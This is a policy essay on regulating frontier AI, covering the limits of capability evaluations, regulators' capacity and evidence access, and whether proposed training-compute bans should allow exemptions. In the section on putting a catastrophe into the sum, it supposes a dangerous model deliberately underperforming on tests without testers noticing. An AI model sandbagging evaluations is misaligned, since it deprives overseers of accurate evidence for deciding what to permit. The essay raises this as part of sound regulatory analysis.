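### Tests that run out

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's ability by its "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks whose answers can be checked. METR added those tasks because the old ones were becoming too easy, and when a model solves nearly everything in a test, its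 score gives only a lower limit on its ability. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, April 2026) discussed this problem when METR's range for one estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours.

Work without a checkable answer is even harder to score. METR asked models to design new AI tests, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). That is evidence of a weakness, but it depends on the opinion of a few experts. A regulator that granted an exemption based on similar opinions would have trouble defending its decision to a rival developer or in court.

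These problems matter most for the strongest models, which few people would want to exempt. A model like Pangu Ultra would now be far behind the leaders, and existing tests are still hard enough to show its limits. If such a model does badly across many attempts, with good tools and plenty of computation, the regulator can be fairly confident that it is weak. It is much harder for a developer to prove that a leading model lacks one dangerous ability. The EU sensibly puts the burden of proof on developers, so a developer with inconclusive results keeps its duties.

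### Staff, time and the developer's own evidence

A METR review at Anthropic gives some idea of how much work a careful investigation takes. Four researchers spent 11 weeks there examining how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). In total, that is about one person's working year.

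If each exemption review took about one person-year, the 36 people in the European AI Office's evaluation unit could complete about 36 a year by doing nothing else. Ten contested classifications a year would take more than a quarter of the unit's time. The cost would be manageable. If a researcher costs $500,000 a year with overheads, each review would cost the regulator about half of the $1 million assumed in the worked example, although the developer would have expenses too.

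Access to evidence is a bigger obstacle. METR could publish the main conclusions of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep rivals from learning things that could speed up their work. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. A regulator could legally demand documents that METR has to ask for, but it would face the same conflict when it published its reasons. As in the refinery programme, outsiders might learn who got an exemption without being able to judge whether the decision was right.

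Regulators also can't safely rely on a developer's own summary. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report about automated research and found that this part did not adequately support its conclusion. The reviewers thought a staff survey provided little evidence of overall risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the company's case rested substantially on internal evidence the public could not see. The reviewers had asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions. The conclusion may still have been correct, but an official without comparable expertise might have accepted weak reasoning for it.

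*Frontier AI Auditing* describes four levels of assurance that an outside audit could give. Auditors rely more on what the company tells them at the lower levels, and could rule out significant deception only at the highest. The paper concludes that the top two levels are not yet feasible. It also warns that changes to a model or its surrounding software can make an accurate finding misleading within days or weeks, so a year-long exemption could easily remain in force after the evidence for it is out of date.

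Governments can get expertise from outside evaluators. METR, for example, gives technical assistance to the European AI Office and has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. But those companies also give METR access to models and let it use them for free. If the same evaluators advise a regulator on exemptions, they will be judging companies whose cooperation they need for other work. A legal right of access to models would make them less dependent on that cooperation.

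### Few applicants and lobbied lines

Defenders of exceptions can reply that frontier AI has few developers, so a regulator can examine each application closely. The cost estimate supports them. However, the EPA's 175 decisions in August 2025 concerned only 38 refineries, and having so few did not make the agency's answers consistent. Most of the inconsistency came from changes in what officials meant by hardship, which closer study of each refinery would not have prevented. With few applicants, each one can also matter more politically. A government that regards an AI company as a national champion might press for its exemption much harder than for one importer's.

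Companies lobby over fixed lines too. *Protection for Free?* (Ludema, Mayda and Mishra, 2013) examines bills between 1999 and 2006 in which Congress itself suspended tariffs on particular goods. Companies lobbied for and against these bills, although no agency had discretion to grant an exclusion. In the refinery programme, Congress asked for a second study after the first found no hardship, and later lowered the score needed for relief. The French and German push for a higher European threshold is the same kind of lobbying. Removing officials' discretion therefore moves some of the lobbying to the legislature.

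A company that lobbies for a higher threshold has to win the same relief for every competitor below the new number, and everyone can see the result. It can instead request an exemption for itself alone, and try again next year or under the next administration. The 75,000-barrel limit stayed the same while the EPA applied at least four different approaches to hardship.

Legislators could make an exception more stable by writing numbers into its test. For example, they might exempt a model only if it failed 50 attempts at a specified attack, using specified tools and a specified amount of computation. Officials would have less room to favour an applicant, but developers could train models to do badly on a test they knew in advance. To prevent this, the regulator would have to keep some tasks secret and replace them regularly, so its staff would still decide how hard the test was.

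## Whether bans on dangerous AI should allow exemptions

Under the laws described so far, a developer above the threshold may build its model as long as it meets certain duties. If officials wrongly refuse it an exemption, it has to pay to comply. Some recent proposals would instead forbid developers to train such models, because supporters of these bans think a single model could destroy humanity. Wrongly refusing an exemption would deprive the developer and its customers of the whole model, and wrongly granting one could do far more harm. Since both kinds of mistake become more serious, it isn't obvious whether the higher stakes favor allowing exemptions.

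### Proposed limits on training

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contained a draft treaty for a moratorium on dangerous AI development, which borrowed from the agreements on nuclear and chemical weapons. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight more recent proposals, four of which set an absolute limit on the compute used in a training run. The limit is 10^24 operations in one, 10^25 in another and 10^27 in the other two. Three of the four also require developers to get permission for runs above a lower threshold, which is 10^22 operations in the strictest proposal and 10^25 in the two most permissive.

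A training compute limit of 10^27 FLOP would not have stopped any known model, not even Grok 4, while a limit of 10^24 FLOP would have stopped DeepSeek-R1, Pangu Ultra and dozens of others.

### A treaty that bans and exempts

The lowest proposed limit comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants governments to halt the development of more capable AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Like current laws, the treaty limits compute as a proxy for ability.

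| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | Free of any report or approval |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Needs advance notice and written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors; may use only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10^24 | Forbidden, unless the coalition authorises an exemption |
| More than 10^23 spent on further training of a model that predates the treaty | Forbidden |

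Suppose a hospital group wants to use 3 × 10^23 operations to train a model that reads scans. It would have to show the coalition's technical body all its code and data and estimate the total compute. Inspectors from both countries would then visit the data centre, and either side could refuse the run or demand changes. If the model later showed worrying abilities, the technical body could pause the run.

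The technical body could also authorise exemptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else its director-general considers safe. An exemption could allow a run above 10^24 under supervision, or create a presumption of approval for runs in the middle tier. The United States and China could each veto an exemption.

Two other kinds of activity would stay lawful without an application. People could keep using existing models, partly because they did not seem able to contribute much to superintelligence in 2025, and partly because nobody can recall those already available for download. Researchers could also keep working on specific applications such as drug discovery, but not on ways to make general-purpose models more capable or cheaper to train. The draft has no general exemption for defence. Sensitive sites might get less intrusive inspections, but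 the coalition would still have to verify that nobody was using them for forbidden training.

Most of these exemptions are consistent with the treaty's purpose, since a driving system, for example, is not a step towards superintelligence. "Medical technology" is a less reliable category because it describes what a model is for, not what it can do. A very capable general-purpose model sold to doctors might fit the label and still be what the treaty is meant to prevent. Conversely, the director-general could reasonably exempt the protein model ESM3 as an unlikely route to superintelligence, despite the concern about biological weapons.

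Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses, but they used numbers because states argue less about a quantity than about a phrase, as with the 1974 treaty that capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Their draft would also treat any unauthorised training run above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so the coalition would not have to argue about what the developer intended.

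### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill for a national ban in September 2026. It would permanently prohibit superintelligence and impose a pause on the most advanced systems until a new federal department has written safety rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Developers would then need federal approval to deploy such systems, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. Perrigo reported the same month in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) that a bill in Britain also seeks a ban.

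The American bill defines superintelligence by ability, and small differences in wording can change which systems count. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, includes systems that match or exceed people "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Their press release, reprinted by the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers to systems that exceed people "across most domains". A model as good as people at translation, programming and mathematics might meet the first definition but not the second.

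The bill would also ban systems well short of superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of six "precursor" traits, defined in the bill as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and another concerns hacking. The sponsors have said that today's models can already do both. Reason, a libertarian magazine, concludes that the bill would outlaw the leading companies' current models. It adds that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

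The magazine has a good case on the wording it quotes. That wording is partly broad on purpose, because the sponsors want an immediate halt to some abilities that models already have. But forbidding companies to train new models is much less disruptive than forbidding anyone to possess the models they already use, and the MIRI treaty avoids banning possession.

Neither the one-page summary nor the press release mentions an exemption for medicine, research or existing models. The new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a developer might be able to make its model lawful by removing them. But without an exemption for testing, an outside evaluator might be breaking the law by holding a copy of a model to test whether it could automate research.

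Casar said in November that a "skinny bill" against AI that builds better AI would be a priority in the next Congress. Other legislators prefer to judge models individually. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals that would let a new regulator block dangerous models. The strictest, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before any advanced model's release.

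### Why a wrong permission may be final

Regulators can usually take back an exemption, as the FDA did with the animal drug DES. Barnett (2026), who also worked on the MIRI treaty, argues in *The Closing Window* that taking back an exemption would not work for a catastrophically dangerous model. Barnett points out that a developer might need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train such a model, but only a few to run it. The largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines. Even if a developer deleted every copy, it could not prove this to a rival government.

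Expiry dates and reassessment, which help keep other exemptions narrow, would therefore come too late. Officials would have to make the right decision before training finished, based on forecasts and partly trained versions of the system.

Exemptions also make a treaty harder to verify. Inspectors enforcing a flat limit have to establish how much computation took place, but a medical exemption would also require them to establish its purpose by examining code and data that may include trade secrets and patients' records. The developer would have to satisfy a rival state as well as its own regulator. An exemption for defence, like those in European and Californian law, would weaken verification most, because military data centres are where rivals would most expect to find a secret project. Barnett expects governments to resist inspection of those sites, but notes that the United States and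 the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

A ban can also exempt an activity because compliance would be hard to verify. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests left out underground explosions because they were hard to detect. Testing continued underground, and the United States and the Soviet Union needed a separate treaty in 1974 to limit the size of the explosions.

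One country's exemption may also lead to another's. If the coalition let an American company train a medical model with 3 × 10^24 operations, China could ask for the same treatment for a model that designs materials. Since each country can veto the other's exemptions, they might trade approvals, and the number of exemptions would depend on bargaining rather than evidence of safety. They might just as easily veto every request. No treaty of this kind is in force, so both outcomes are guesses.

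### What a strict ban would lose

A limit of 10^24 operations with no exemptions would stop much work that has little to do with superintelligence. For example, a company could not train a large driving system, even if the model learned only from road footage and could do nothing except steer. The ban would have to stay in force for decades while voters, patients and companies noticed such losses. Barnett accepts part of this argument and wants existing models to stay in use because that would make restraint politically easier.

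The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a similar bargain, in which states that gave up nuclear weapons kept access to peaceful nuclear technology under inspection. It has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea acquired them after having been a member. Scher and colleagues consider that record inadequate for superintelligence, which they think nobody can be allowed to build even once.

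An exemption for safety research has an additional justification. The MIRI treaty is supposed to last until researchers have a record, over several years, of solving the problem of controlling AI systems. If the ban prevented them from testing suitable models, it would delay the knowledge governments need to end it.

Other researchers doubt that the danger justifies a broad ban. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues find it unclear how far automated AI research would speed up progress or create severe risks. They want governments to target only development that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and to interfere as little as possible with the spread of existing AI. They also worry that a public backlash could lead to badly reasoned measures, such as sweeping bans on data centres. A ban with no exemptions for harmless work would go further than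 they recommend unless legislators defined it very narrowly.

### Putting a catastrophe into the sum

In the earlier worked example, exceptions cost less than a strict rule only if *bL* was below 13, where *b* is the chance that reviewers exempt a given dangerous model and *L* is the average resulting loss in millions of dollars. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, a little less than the world produces in a year, and a wrongly exempted model had one chance in 1,000 of causing it. *L* would then be about 100,000, and exceptions would cost less only if reviewers exempted fewer than about one in 7,700 dangerous models.

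However, the limit of 13 assumed that a strict rule cost the developer of each harmless model $5 million in needless compliance. A ban costs the whole value of the model. If *V* is that value, the condition becomes:

*bL* < 3.6*V* − 5

With *V* at 5, this gives 13 again. If each harmless model is worth $1 billion, *V* is 1,000 and *bL* can be as high as 3,595.

| Chance that a wrongly exempted model causes the catastrophe | Approximate *L* | Highest tolerable *b* if *V* is 5 | Highest tolerable *b* if *V* is 1,000 |
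|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 1.3% | Any |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.013% | 3.6% |
| 1 in 10 | 10,000,000 | 0.00013% | 0.036% |

No existing test could support the error rates in the bottom row. If one dangerous model in 100 deliberately underperformed and the testers couldn't tell, *b* would be at least 1 percent no matter how many attempts they made.

The table also shows how much depends on the probability of catastrophe, which nobody can measure. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) calls catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, which would put such a model below the bottom row. Someone who shares the doubts of Fist and colleagues might choose the top row.

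Which row applies also depends on the applicant. Even on MIRI's view, a driving system trained on road footage is very unlikely to turn out to be superhuman at everything, and inspectors can examine the footage. Both *b* and *L* are therefore much lower than for a general-purpose model whose developer promises to use it only in hospitals. A large *L* is a strong reason not to exempt general-purpose models, but a weak reason not to exempt narrow systems whose limits inspectors can check.

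The size of the possible loss can't determine where the limit should be. If human extinction is an infinite loss, as some people would treat it, then no error rate above zero is tolerable. That reasoning would forbid even a run of 10^22 operations, which also has some tiny chance of ending in disaster. Scher and colleagues allow such runs because models of that size have so far appeared innocuous. This is a judgement based on evidence, and an official would need to make the same kind of judgement to grant an exemption.

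A ban that is too strict to last can also lead to catastrophe. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent without a treaty and zero under a strict treaty, but the strict treaty has an even chance of surviving. The overall risk is 5 percent. If exemptions raised the treaty's chance of survival to 60 percent, but left a 0.5 percent risk of catastrophe if it survived, the overall risk would fall to 4.3 percent. If they instead led to further demands that cut the treaty's chance of survival to 45 percent, the overall risk would rise to about 5.7 percent. These figures are invented, but they show that someone who cares only about preventing catastrophe could support exemptions if they expected them to hold the coalition together.

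### A low limit with exceptions or a high one without

A high limit is itself a very large exemption. Raising a flat limit from 10^24 to 10^27 permits every model in between without review, including any that are dangerous. Even mediocre reviewers would catch some of those. But if no model in that range is dangerous, the high limit avoids all the reviews, vetoes and disputes without reducing safety.

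Evidence about where the danger begins therefore matters more than the choice between strictness and flexibility. No known model has caused a catastrophe, which favours a high limit for now, but this evidence will go out of date as training becomes more efficient. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues assume, a level of ability that takes 10^27 operations today would take 10^24 in just over six years. This is why they want to restrict research as well as compute.

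A high limit is easier to police. Under the treaty's assumptions about chip speed, 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need about four months to perform 10^27 operations. Reaching 10^24 in the same time would take only 100 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten found that outsiders can detect most facilities of around 10,000 chips, mainly by satellite, because of their unusual cooling equipment. A facility with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre shipping container and has no distinctive appearance. The estimate for larger sites rests on a single study, and even a facility with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice if its owner is trying to hide it.

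A small breach of a low limit need not be dangerous. If danger began at 10^26 operations, someone cheating with 100 hidden chips would pass a limit of 10^24 in four months but would need more than 30 years to reach the dangerous level. That gap gives inspectors time to find the chips. A limit set exactly where danger begins would leave no such margin, and nobody knows where that point is.

The two proposals with a limit of 10^27 combine a fixed threshold with case-by-case decisions. They require licences from 10^25 upwards, which leaves room for officials' judgement where a mistake is less likely to be catastrophic, and they allow no exemptions above 10^27. The MIRI treaty sets its limit lower, at 10^24, but lets its technical body authorise runs above it. The treaty could remove much of the risk from these exemptions by allowing them only for narrow systems, and only when inspectors can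 confirm from the training data that the system is narrow.
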